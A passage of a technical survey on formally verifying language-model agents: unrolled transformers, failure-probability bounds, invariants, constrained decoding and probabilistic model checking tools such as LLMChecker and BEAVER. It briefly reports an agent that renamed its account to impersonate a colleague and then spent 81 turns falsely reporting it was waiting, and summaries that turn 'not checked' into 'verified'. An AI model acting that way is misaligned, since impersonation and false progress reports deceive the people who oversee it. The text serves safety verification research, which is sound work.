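Checking a supplied output can be faster than generating it. Suppose someone claims that a model answers a certain prompt with "the file is empty". One pass over the prompt and answer together gives the model's most likely next token after the prompt, after "the", after "the file" and so on. If each of these tokens matches the answer, greedy decoding would have produced exactly this text, because each match keeps the context the same as in greedy decoding. *ProVe* (2026), a method for faster text generation, uses this reasoning to accept several proposed tokens at once without changing the greedy output.

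The induction assumes that one long pass gives the same numbers as many short ones, but rounding can make them differ. Feng and Stiller reproduced every output when they repeated their single-prompt runs in the same order, so such a check can be reliable when the model is always run the same way.

### Covering many traces

Feng and Stiller proved that deciding whether no prompt in a set leaks a secret is co-NP-complete. How much harder this becomes with random sampling depends on whether the sampled tokens go back into the model. If the model samples only once, at the end, from a table of probabilities that the verifier can compute, the verifier only has to add up the probabilities of the entries that leak the secret. An agent feeds sampled tokens back into the model, so the probability of a leak is a sum over all possible sequences of random choices. Deciding whether this sum exceeds one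 half is PP-complete, even for one given prompt. PP contains NP and consists of problems that amount to deciding whether more than half of a computation's random choices lead to "yes".

Much of this extra difficulty comes from demanding an exact threshold. If the probability is known to be either below 1 percent or above 5 percent, about 10,000 sampled runs are enough to tell which, with 99.9 percent confidence. But this test covers only one prompt, and finding the worst prompt is still hard.

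### The unrolled language model

Unrolling works on a language model much as it does on a recurrent policy, with one copy of the network for each decoding step. Each copy's output determines a token that is fed into the first layer of the next copy, so for a model with L layers and an output of T tokens, the longest path through the unrolled network has T × L layers.

The number of attention scores grows faster than the depth. The position of the t-th generated token attends to the n prompt tokens and to t generated tokens, including itself. Over the whole output, each head in each layer therefore computes

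(n + 1) + (n + 2) + … + (n + T) = nT + T(T + 1)/2

scores. The table gives the totals for a 1,000-token prompt and a model with 32 layers.

| Tokens generated | Layers on the longest path | Attention scores per head and layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,200 | 105,050 |
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 1.5 million |
| 10,000 | 320,000 | 60 million |
| 100,000 | 3.2 million | 5.1 billion |

These totals assume that the copies share the keys and values of earlier tokens. If every copy recomputed the whole text, the count would be cubic in T, about 170 trillion for the last row. The early unrolling method for recurrent policies grew cubically for the same reason, and keeping the memory as a variable reduced the growth to linear. For a transformer, sharing keys and values reduces it only to quadratic.

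Running the model also takes 5.1 billion scores, which graphics processors handle routinely. Verification is harder because, when the prompt can vary, a score may be a product of two uncertain quantities that needs its own bounds. Ataei's certificates for single heads of GPT-2 covered at most 13 tokens when the query could vary.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that runs of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million tokens. If a context could hold a whole run of that length, each head would compute about 200 trillion scores. With a window of 200,000 tokens, each position attends to at most 200,000 others, which limits the total to 4 trillion. Once the window is full, the number of scores grows in proportion to the length of the trace.

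An engineer verifying an agent also has to decide how many steps to unroll before knowing how long the run will be. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. A bounded proof has to cover the longest run the engineer cares about, which may be several times longer than a successful one.

### Certified tokens and branching

Choosing a token can remove uncertainty as well as create it. Suppose a user may replace one word of the prompt with a synonym, and the verifier shows that the same first output token has the highest score whichever word is used. The next copy of the network then receives that token's exact embedding at that position instead of a range. A recurrent policy's memory is not reset to an exact value in this way, and in Hosseini and colleagues' example the computed range for z grew by one unit at every step.

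Long outputs are easier to verify than the depth of the unrolled network suggests. A verifier can guess the whole output, for instance by running the model on one of the prompts. It propagates bounds once through the prompt and the guessed output, and checks that the guessed token has the highest score at every position. If it does, the induction for a single trace proves that every prompt in the set leads to this output. The bounds pass through L layers instead of T × L because the guessed tokens enter the network as constants.

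Uncertainty about the prompt remains, however. The keys and values at the changed word are still ranges, and every later position can attend to them. Above the first layer, the generated tokens have uncertain keys and values too, because attention has mixed in information from the prompt. The proof must show that the guessed token still scores highest at all T positions, and it fails if the margin at any one of them is too small for the bounds to confirm.

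If the verifier can't certify a token, it has to follow every candidate that might be the model's output. Suppose this happens at one position in a hundred, with two candidates each time. An output of 1,000 tokens then has ten such positions and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible traces. An output of 10,000 tokens has about 10³⁰. A single tool result can add many more traces, since a result with ten unknown digits has ten billion possible values.

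In a recurrent policy, two branches merge if they reach the same memory and the same environment state. But two contexts that differ in one token stay different until the context manager drops that token, even if the difference no longer matters. Sampling adds more branches, one for every token that the sampler might draw. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) unrolls generation into a Markov chain, and methods of this type have to prune the tree of outputs. A verifier can't in general skip to the end of a long chain of thought either, because Le and colleagues' hierarchy theorem rules out a universal shortcut.

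### Failure probabilities over a long run

A verifier might instead prove that, in every context, the next step breaks a rule with probability at most p. The probability of at least one violation over T steps is then at most pT, whether or not the steps are independent. If p is one in a million and T is 100,000, this bound is 10 percent. Assuming independence would lower it only to about 9.5 percent.

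To guarantee at most 1 percent over the same run, p would have to be one in ten million. Over 20 million steps, a bound of one in a million per step adds up to 20, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

Testing can't easily establish such a small p. A tester who sees no failure in N independent trials can be 95 percent confident only that p is below about 3/N. Showing that p is below one in ten million therefore takes about 30 million trials without a failure, and the result applies only to contexts drawn the same way as the test contexts.

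### Whether errors compound or get repaired

The same arithmetic underlies a well-known objection to language models. If each token has an independent probability e of being an error that the model can't undo, an output of T tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ᵀ. With e at 1 percent, that probability falls to one half after about 70 tokens. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the most-cited version of the objection to a 2022 paper by Yann LeCun.

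Miranda accepts the algebra but doubts that it describes real systems. The algebra assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that nothing repairs them. But a proof checker, for example, can detect a wrong step and let the model try again.

Wang and colleagues illustrate how much repair could matter with a three-state Markov chain. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, while a contaminated run fails irreversibly with probability 0.05 and becomes clean again with probability r. The chance of avoiding failure for 100 steps is about 0.1 without repair and about 0.6 with r = 0.25. Repair only delays the decline, because irreversible failure is still possible. Extending the calculation to 1,000 steps with the same r gives a survival probability of about 1 percent.

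For a safety property, only the irreversible state matters. An agent can correct a mistaken belief about a file, but it can't take back customer data it has sent to a stranger. Correcting a mistake improves safety only to the extent that the mistake would have made a later violation more likely.

Agents seem to repair their mistakes more often when something alerts them. *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated survival world, found that most agents eventually recovered from explicit error messages, often after a lot of trial and error. They did much worse with forgotten steps, which produced no message. *ReflectPO* (2026) measured recovery in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on tasks with many tool calls. The model later repaired 18.7 percent of its erroneous steps and corrected every error in only 14.2 percent of the runs that contained any.

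Studies of failed runs give more pessimistic results. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that agents rarely catch and correct their first mistake. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs, and the original fault typically came about 18 percent of the way through. In 72 percent of the runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. Neither result gives a recovery rate for agents in general, because both exclude runs in which the agent noticed its mistake and went on to succeed.

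Researchers also disagree about whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the rate is constant per minute of the time a human would need for the task. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would then succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 80 percent of 20-minute tasks. Later curve fits suggested that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and Ord changed his mind in 2026.

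But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves can't settle the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent starts 50 hard tasks, of which it fails 50 percent per hour, and 50 easy ones, of which it fails 10 percent per hour. In the first hour it fails on 30 of the 100 tasks. In the second it fails on 17 of the remaining 70, or 24 percent. The overall rate drops because fewer hard tasks are left, even though the rate for each kind of task stays the same.

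Zhao also tested whether early steps are as reliable in a long task as in a short one. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. An error rate measured in short runs may therefore underestimate the rate in long ones. The bound pT avoids this problem only if p holds in every context the agent can reach, including the longest.

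### Loops in a growing context

Bounds that grow with T don't help if an agent has no time limit. For recurrent policies, lasso search and inductive invariants can sometimes give an answer for runs of unlimited length.

Lasso search can't find a repeated state while the context only grows, even if the agent's behaviour repeats. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) shows an agent with a very small model, qwen2.5-0.5b, making the same failing file-write call five times in a row. Wang et al. describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

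The output of some transformers provably either stops or ends up repeating. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, study models with fixed precision, deterministic token choice and no position codes. Such a model can detect that some earlier output token meets a condition, but not where that token is. Once a token has met a condition, the condition stays met, because no tokens are deleted. There are finitely many conditions, so after some point no new one is met. From then on, the next token depends only on the latest one, so the output either stops or repeats in a cycle. The proof is for transformers that process the input and the output in separate parts, but Ahvonen and colleagues note that a similar argument covers the decoder-only design of most language models.

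A verifier for these models could search for a lasso using a much smaller state: the latest token and the conditions met so far. But most language models use position codes, which Ahvonen and colleagues leave to future work.

When the context manager starts to delete the oldest tokens, repetition in the text can become a true lasso. Suppose a greedy model with a 200,000-token window keeps producing the same call and receiving the same error message, which together take 50 tokens. After 4,000 repetitions the window contains nothing else, and the context then returns to the same value every 50 tokens. A lasso also requires the files to stay the same, and even a changing timestamp in the error message would prevent it.

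### Invariants over contexts

An inductive invariant doesn't need any state to recur. Let I again be the set of all contexts in which a successful login comes before any access to customer data. To show that I is an invariant, a verifier has to prove four things:

1. Every starting prompt is in I.
2. If a context in I contains no login, the model never completes a command that accesses the data.
3. Adding any possible tool result to a context in I gives another context in I.
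4. When the context manager shortens a context in I, the result is still in I.

The second condition is a satisfiability problem about a single decoding step, so it doesn't involve T, and the ranges pass through the model's L layers only once. But the contexts may still fill the whole window. An invariant therefore replaces a long trace with one problem about very long inputs, which current verifiers can't solve for a model of realistic size.

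Feng and Stiller's easy case is an exception. Their polynomial-time algorithm for models with short attention windows and one global head works for any set of prompts that a finite automaton can describe. The prompts with no login so far form such a set, so the algorithm could check the second condition for these models if they choose between only two tokens.

The other conditions can fail in less obvious ways. A web page might contain text that looks exactly like the record of a successful login, so the definition of I has to rely on something that outside text can't imitate, such as a special token that only the surrounding program can insert. Summaries pose a similar risk. Wang and colleagues warn that a summary may turn "not checked" into "verified", and a summary that invents a login would take the context out of I.

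In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that yields an invariant for contexts of any length. It applies to a large class of decoder-only transformers whose position codes stay within a bounded region. For every ε there is a δ, independent of the text's length, such that changing at most a fraction δ of the tokens, while keeping the last token the same, moves the next-token probabilities by at most ε.

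Suppose such a model has learned to continue a long row of zeros with another zero, by a margin that doesn't shrink as the row gets longer. Let I be the set of all sufficiently long texts that end in zero and in which at most a fraction δ of the other symbols are nonzero. If δ is small enough, greedy decoding adds a zero to any text in I. The new text also ends in zero, and its fraction of nonzero symbols is no larger, so it is in I too. By induction, the model writes zeros forever once it starts from a text in I.

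Pasten and colleagues found the predicted insensitivity in existing language models. They gave each model 190 zeros with some symbols changed at random. Changing one symbol never altered the next token, and changing nine had no effect on most of the models. Changes near the end of the text mattered most.

This invariant exists because the model ignores rare differences, which is a serious weakness in an agent. Pasten and colleagues prove that a model with this property can't learn the sequence 1010010001…, where the gaps between the ones keep growing, because almost all of its symbols are zeros. An agent with a context of 200,000 tokens has to notice a single line that withdraws permission. The theorem also doesn't give the size of δ for a particular model.

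Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, give an algorithm that works from the weights of a trained model. It tries to prove that the model's output after a given text stays the same whatever else one adds, up to a chosen length. Apart from logarithmic factors, its running time is proportional to the square of the length of the fixed text plus the cube of the length of the added text, so allowing ten times as much added text can take a thousand times as long. They tested it on a one-layer transformer.

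### Constrained decoding

An engineer can also enforce an invariant with constrained decoding. A program outside the model tracks which tokens may come next and removes all the others before the next token is chosen. If every tool call must follow a certain format, the program can turn that format into a finite automaton. After each token, the automaton moves to a new state, which determines the next set of allowed tokens.

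The proof is then a short induction that doesn't involve the model's weights. The empty output is a valid beginning, and adding an allowed token to a valid beginning produces another valid beginning. With 128 automaton states and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an ordinary computer can check all 12.8 million combinations in seconds. The checking time doesn't depend on the size of the model or the length of the trace.

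*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a system for proving that a company ran a language model correctly, includes constraints of this kind with automata of up to 128 states. It allows the model's numerical scores a small tolerance for rounding, but it checks exactly that each token was allowed and that the automaton moved to the right state. Its automata also have no dead ends, so the output can always reach a valid finish. (Nothing guarantees that the model will actually get there, since a format may allow text of any length.)

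Constraints also reduce branching, because at some positions the format allows only one option, such as the name of a required field. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) observes that these forced tokens depend only on the state of the constraint. The verifier can therefore determine them without bounding any scores, even if the prompt is completely unknown.

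The login rule needs only two automaton states, "logged in" and "not logged in". In the "not logged in" state, the program removes any token that would complete an access command. It should switch states when the login tool returns success, not when the model writes that it has logged in. This avoids the problems with imitated records and faulty summaries, because the login status is no longer stored in the context.

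Constrained decoding can't judge meaning. An automaton can require that a tool call contain a shell command in quotation marks, but shell commands can delete files in many ways, some hidden in scripts that look harmless. Blocking every string containing the word "delete" would stop legitimate work and still miss most of the ways to delete files. To enforce rules about what a command will do, the engineer has to restrict the tools themselves or prove something about the model.

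### State-space language models

State-space models such as Mamba avoid the growing context altogether, because they are recurrent networks. Each layer updates its memory h with every token x by

h ← A(x)h + b(x)

where A(x) is a matrix and b(x) a vector. Unrolling such a model for T tokens takes a number of operations proportional to T, since no position looks back at earlier ones.

Satisfiability is still undecidable for them in general, as *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) proves. The proof uses a model that reads a record of a run of a Minsky machine, a simple computer with two counters that is as powerful as a Turing machine. The first layer adds up the changes to the counters. The next layer compares each instruction with the previous one, which it recovers from a fraction stored in memory. If each input x is 0 or 1 and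 the memory follows h ← h/4 + x, then h is at most 1/12 after two zeros, but between 1/4 and 1/3 after a one followed by a zero. These ranges don't overlap, so a small network can recover the previous value from h. The last layer counts violations, and the model accepts if there are none and the machine has halted.

With a fixed number of bits per value, the problem becomes decidable. As with a finite automaton, the shortest accepted text never leads to the same memory twice, so its length is limited. For a model with L layers, each with d memory entries of b bits, Alsmann and Lange give the limit as 2^(2Ldb). An algorithm can search for this text one token at a time, storing only the current memory and a counter, so the problem is in PSPACE. The table gives the results for models like Mamba, in which A(x) is diagonal and depends on the input.

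| Restriction | Satisfiability |
|---|---|
| None, or precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length | Undecidable |
| At most n tokens, with running time measured against n | NP-complete |
| At most n tokens, with running time measured against the binary digits of n | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| Constant number of bits per value, at least six | PSPACE-complete |

At fixed precision, verifying a state-space model is probably easier than verifying a transformer with arbitrary position codes (NEXPTIME-hard) or unique hard attention (EXPSPACE-complete). The problem is still PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in the worst case. But the methods for recurrent policies apply, and a greedy state-space model with fixed precision and no outside tools must either stop or enter a lasso, where it repeats the same cycle of states forever.

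The fixed memory also limits what the model can do. Zubić, Soldá and colleagues (2024), in *Limits of Deep Learning*, prove that state-space models with finite precision can recognise only what a finite automaton can. They also study questions such as "When was Chopin's father born?", where the prompt first lists everyone's father and then everyone's date of birth. For n people, a one-layer model with d memory entries of p bits gets the answer wrong with probability at least

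(n log₂ n − (d² + d)p) / (3n log₂ n)

if the second list is random. With d = 16 and p = 32, this is about 4 percent for 1,000 people and 31 percent for 10,000. A transformer doesn't have to compress the lists, because it can look up both entries in the text.

Some models, such as Jamba, combine state-space layers with attention layers. If even one layer attends to the whole text, the state again includes the keys and values of every earlier token, and the number of attention scores computed in that layer grows with the square of the trace length.

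## Model checking the text and actions a model produces

Bound propagation can't yet handle large transformers, but a verifier can instead check a model's outputs without analysing its weights. The verifier runs the model on a prompt and records the probability of each next token, or the action the model chooses. It repeats this for every text or situation that can follow, which gives a Markov chain that a program called a model checker can analyse. The full chain over contexts has far too many states to list, so the verifier builds only the part that the model can reach from one starting point. This method needs no bounds on the network's internal values, so the same procedure works for a tiny model and for one with 70 billion parameters.

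### A formula about generated text

When the chain describes text generation, each state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. The verifier labels states with facts about the text. Suppose the label "leak" marks every text that contains a customer's email address. In probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), the formula

P≤0.01[◇≤20 leak]

requires that the model write such an address within 20 tokens with probability at most 1 percent.

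A model checker evaluates the formula backwards. A text that contains an address gets the value 1, and a finished text without one gets 0. The value of any other text is the average of its successors' values, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the next text has the value 0.3 with probability 0.1 and the value 0 otherwise, the current text has the value 0.03. If the current text is the prompt, the formula is false. Every step adds a token, so the chain is a tree without loops and one backward pass is enough. The pass is difficult because the tree grows exponentially with the number of tokens.

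### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, prune this tree with a tool called LLMChecker. At each text, it keeps the most probable next tokens, in descending order, until their probabilities add up to at least α or it has kept k tokens. With α = 0.9 and k = 5, it would keep three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.25 and 0.1. If the five most probable tokens had probabilities 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, it would stop after those five, with a total of 0.6. Without the limit k, it might have to keep thousands of tokens to reach α when the distribution is flat.

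The discarded probability goes to an extra end state that represents all the unexplored continuations. LLMChecker doesn't rescale the remaining probabilities, so each text in the tree keeps its probability under the model. It then passes the tree to Storm, an established probabilistic model checker.

The experiments used six models, including Llama 2-7B, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Gemma, with continuations of two to ten tokens. The properties concerned gendered words, sentiment, readability and copying. After "The player won because", Mistral-7B had a 3.65 percent probability of producing male-leaning text within five tokens and a 0.30 percent probability of producing female-leaning text. After the opening words of *Lolita*, Gemma-7B had a 33 percent probability of closely following the novel, compared with 6 percent for Gemma-2B.

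The five-token tree for Mistral had about 260,000 states. It took more than six hours to build and about seven more to check each property. Gemma-7B needed only 94 states for the same prompt and settings, because it concentrated its probability on very few tokens. In a two-token test on Gemma-2B with α = 0.9, raising the cap k from 9 to 32,000 made the chain 19 times larger but changed the result only from 0.4 to 0.5 percent.

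Gross and colleagues call these results exact, which is true of the pruned process. The Mistral test used α = 0.8, and 0.8⁵ is about 0.33, so the settings guarantee at most that a third of the model's probability is inside the tree. The probability outside the tree may be much larger than the difference between 3.65 and 0.30 percent, so the result doesn't prove that the full model leans male after this prompt.

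### How much probability a tree leaves out

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, state the general rule that a tree of depth L contains at least α^L of the total probability if the probabilities of the tokens kept at each step sum to at least the threshold α. This guarantee is lost if the cap k stops the selection before the sum reaches α.

Suppose a verifier keeps three tokens at each step for ten steps. The tree has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 leaves, and building it takes 29,524 runs of the model, one for each text the verifier extends. If the three tokens always have a combined probability of 0.9, the leaves have a total probability of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349, and the tree omits the other 65.1 percent. If the verifier found all 59,049 texts harmless, it would have proved only that the probability of a harmful one is at most 65.1 percent.

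| Probability kept at each step | Left out after 10 steps | Left out after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.4% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 65.1% | over 99.99% |
| 99% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

LLMChecker's ten-token test used k = 3 and α = 0.6, the settings in the first row. Its trees had only 3,906 states for Gemma-2B and 20,953 for Llama 2-7B, because one or two tokens were often enough to reach the 60 percent threshold.

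Keeping a fixed number of the most likely tokens does not by itself guarantee that they hold much of the probability. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) points out that if all tokens in a vocabulary V are equally likely, the top k hold only k/|V| of the probability, which is 0.003 percent for three tokens out of 100,000. Real distributions are much more concentrated, but the number of possible outputs still grows with length. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures concentration by a branching factor, the average effective number of plausible next tokens. Even with a branching factor of 1.2, an output of 100 tokens has 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 80 million, effective possibilities.

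### Upper and lower bounds

The verifier can bound the true probability of breaking a rule by counting the discarded probability as uncertain. Suppose the explored texts that break the rule have a total probability of 0.02, and the unexplored texts have a total probability of 0.05. The true probability is then between 0.02, if no unexplored text breaks the rule, and 0.07, if they all do. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, a 2026 paper from the laboratory that built LLMChecker, proves that such intervals are sound.

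Its first case study is a four-layer GPT-2 model with a 53-token vocabulary that plans the manufacturing operations for a part. Trained on 15 percent of the data, the model got every test plan right under greedy decoding, but the verifier could trace only 90.7 percent of the model's probability, on average, to well-formed plans. With 70 percent of the data, that share rose to 97.4 percent, so the true average probability of a well-formed plan is between 97.4 and 100 percent. The model can receive only 7,840 different part descriptions, so a verifier could check every possible input.

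The method can also find the most likely violation. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each token is given the length −log p, where p is its probability, the most likely text is the shortest path through the tree. A standard algorithm finds this path quickly. For the version with the least training data, the most likely badly ordered plan had a probability of 0.35 percent and began with a grinding operation that belongs at the end.

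The second case study, a generator of chemical formulas with 87 million parameters and about 2,700 tokens, needed much larger trees. With a limit of 20 tokens, the trees averaged 13,150 states and took eight minutes each to build. For 181 of 200 prompts, the tree contained at least one complete formula for a chemically impossible molecule.

### BEAVER

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) improves the bounds by always extending the most likely unfinished text. Its verifier stores the explored texts in a tree of prefixes and can stop at any time with valid bounds.

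In BEAVER's toy example, a user asks for a command that lists all files. A response breaks the rule if it contains `rm` (which deletes files), `chmod` (which changes permissions) or the name of a system file. The first run of the model gives `ls` a probability of 0.60, `echo` 0.15, `rm` 0.12 and three other options the rest. After eight runs, BEAVER has found three complete harmless responses with probabilities 0.30, 0.18 and 0.10, and one harmful response with probability 0.09. The probability of a harmless response is therefore at least 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.58 and at most 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

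BEAVER can also count a text as harmful as soon as `rm` or `chmod` appears, because no later token can undo that. This saves three runs and lowers the upper bound to 0.83. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that extends one text per run can resolve all texts above a chosen probability in fewer runs than extending the most likely text first.

The tests covered five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each task used a sample of 300 prompts that combined a request with instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the results don't describe ordinary use. A prompt counts as safe if the model's probability of obeying the rule is proven to be at least 0.9, risky if it is proven to be lower, and open if neither is proven. The table shows the number of prompts in each category for outputs of up to 32 tokens.

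| Model | Insecure code: safe / risky / open | Toxic text: safe / risky / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 103 / 143 | 142 / 54 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59 / 117 / 124 | 1 / 281 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 / 120 / 161 | 0 / 262 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57 / 97 / 146 | 74 / 93 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25 / 155 / 120 | 1 / 279 / 20 |

Across the five models, 46 percent of the code prompts and 21 percent of the toxicity prompts remained unresolved. On a third task, where the model might reveal an email address in at most 16 tokens, only 6 percent of prompts remained unresolved. Each prompt took about two minutes on the longer tasks, with 32 prompts running at once on one graphics processor, or on two processors for the largest model.

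Tighter bounds quickly become expensive. For Qwen3-4B on the code task, Wadhwa and colleagues lowered the probability below which BEAVER ignores a text:

| Ignores texts below | Runs of the model per prompt | Average gap between the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 219 | 0.393 |
| 0.1% | 1,161 | 0.247 |
| 0.01% | 6,126 | 0.153 |

Each row uses about five times as many runs as the one before, and the gap shrinks by a little under 40 percent. If that trend continued, reducing the gap to 0.01 would take on the order of 100 million runs per prompt, for an output of only 32 tokens.

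The decoding rule makes a large difference. The figures above are for plain sampling at temperature 1. With a temperature of 0.7 and a sampler that discards unlikely tokens, BEAVER needed 305 runs on the code task and left nine of the 300 prompts open. With greedy decoding, it needed 27 runs and left none open. An engineer who knows the decoding rule in advance should therefore verify the model under that rule.

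On the toxicity task, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method, with 4.4 times fewer runs. But the sampling method was a weak baseline, because it only added up the probabilities of the distinct responses it drew. If a model breaks a rule in 70 percent of its responses, an ordinary statistical test usually needs only about 20 samples to show that the prompt is risky. BEAVER's advantages over such a test are that its result is certain and that it lists the harmful responses with their probabilities.

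For rare failures, a lower bound is much easier to obtain than a useful upper bound. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the model's internal vectors to guide a search for harmful outputs of up to 128 tokens. Each harmful text found has a known probability, so the sum of these probabilities is a sound lower bound, even though the guidance may be unreliable. In one test on Llama 3.2 3B, the search proved that the failure probability was at least 6 × 10⁻⁷. Sampling the same number of tokens gave an upper limit of 4.9 percent at 95 percent confidence, about 80,000 times higher. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) bounds the probability that a model reproduces a given text almost word for word, and finds that its simplest upper bound is often too loose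 to use.

### This prompt, this model, this length

A BEAVER result covers one prompt, one set of weights, one decoding method and one maximum length. It also depends on the program that decides whether a response breaks the rule being checked. For toxicity, that program is a trained classifier, whose mistakes can make the guarantee wrong. The recorded probabilities can also vary slightly between runs. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated an identical run, the verdict changed for three to six of the 300 prompts.

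A result for one prompt may not hold for a similar one. In the LLMChecker experiments, replacing "player" with "athlete" or "champ" led to much more male-leaning text than replacing it with "contestant" or "jock". Wadhwa and colleagues deal with this by sampling. They compute bounds that are certain for each of 300 random prompts, then infer statistically, with 95 percent confidence, that each model is risky on at least 42 percent of all the prompts in their email-address collection.

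They treat chain of thought in the same way, because it is too long for a tree. They sample a chain, add it to the prompt, and bound the probability of a bad answer after that chain. On the code task, they looked at chains whose draft code passed the security check. Of these chains, 22 percent for one reasoning model and 49 percent for another led to an answer that BEAVER certified as risky. In the cases they inspected, the draft stopped before the insecure line, so an engineer who checked only the reasoning would have missed the problem.

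An agent might need only 32 tokens for one short tool call. The tool's result then becomes part of a new prompt, so a proof about the whole run needs another tree for every result the tool could return.

### Language models as memoryless policies

The method goes further if the verifier records actions instead of tokens and the model sees only the current situation. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) check language models on small tasks that they describe as Markov decision processes, where the agent chooses an action in each state and the action determines the probabilities of the next states.

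One task is Frozen Lake, a 4 × 4 grid with four holes, where the agent has to get from one corner to the opposite one. It moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. The verifier handles each state s in three steps:

1. An encoder I writes a prompt that contains the rules and the agent's position, and asks for the name of one action.
2. The language model f answers, with a fixed random seed so that the same prompt gives the same answer.
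3. A parser O turns the answer into an action. If the answer is invalid, the parser can use a default action.

The policy is therefore π(s) = O(f(I(s))). Starting from the first state, the verifier gets an action from the policy, adds every state that the action could lead to, and repeats this until no new states appear. Storm then calculates the probability that the agent ever reaches a bad state.

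In the other two tasks, a taxi must not run out of fuel and a trader must not go bankrupt. The table gives the probability of failure for five small open models and for policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards.

| Policy | Taxi: out of fuel | Frozen Lake: falls in | Trader: bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | over 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
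| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's zero on Frozen Lake means its agent is safe, but the agent also never reaches the goal. Its chain contained only four states, too few to include a path there. A policy that always answers "up" would give exactly the reported four states and ten transitions, because it slides back and forth along the top row forever. A second query, for the probability of reaching the goal, would have revealed this failure.

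The taxi comparison is also uneven. The prompt told the language models only to avoid running out of fuel, while the reinforcement-learning policy had learned to carry passengers too. The language models tested are far weaker than those in current agents, so the experiment is better evidence about the method than about language models' abilities.

Running the language model took most of the time. Llama needed 678 seconds for the trader's 691 states, about a second per state, whereas checking the reinforcement-learning policy took less than a second in total for 130 states. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before each answer, took more than four hours on the 17 states of Frozen Lake.

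### When history enters the prompt

A memoryless policy is a recurrent policy r(o, h) = (a, h′) whose memory h never changes. The experiments use memoryless policies, so only the environment carries information from one step to the next. They therefore leave out the changing memory that makes an agent's context comparable to a hidden state.

This also makes the verification possible, because the agent can only be in one of 17 states on Frozen Lake (16 cells and an end state for falling in), however long it moves around. Storm can turn the loops between these states into a small system of equations and solve it to find the probability that the agent ever falls in, with no limit on the number of steps. If the prompt also contained the earlier positions, each different history would be a separate state. A move can have three outcomes, so ten moves could produce up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 histories,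 as many as the leaves in the token tree. Because the history grows with every move, the agent would never return to an earlier state, and the verifier would again need a limit on the number of steps.

Repetition is even rarer when the state includes the agent's own messages. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) counts distinct messages and decision states for an agent that solves customers' phone problems. Over 22,538 turns with text, the agent wrote 18,254 distinct messages, even ignoring differences in digits and phone numbers. The decision states, which record the type of problem and the next check to make, took only 69 values in the same task, so the same situations recur even though the text rarely does. Dantas and colleagues include both memory and tool-call history in an agent's state for model checking, so anyone who merges histories has to justify leaving some of that information out.

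In principle, removing history might not reduce performance. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) notes that for properties like these, some memoryless policy is as good as any policy with memory, provided that it sees the whole state. But a coding agent sees only the files it has opened, so it usually needs some memory.

The same model may also act differently when it sees its history. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models tracked a changing state for 100 turns. With the full conversation in the prompt, their accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns, but giving them a verified summary of the state preserved it. A proof about a memoryless policy therefore doesn't apply to an agent that runs the same model on a growing transcript.

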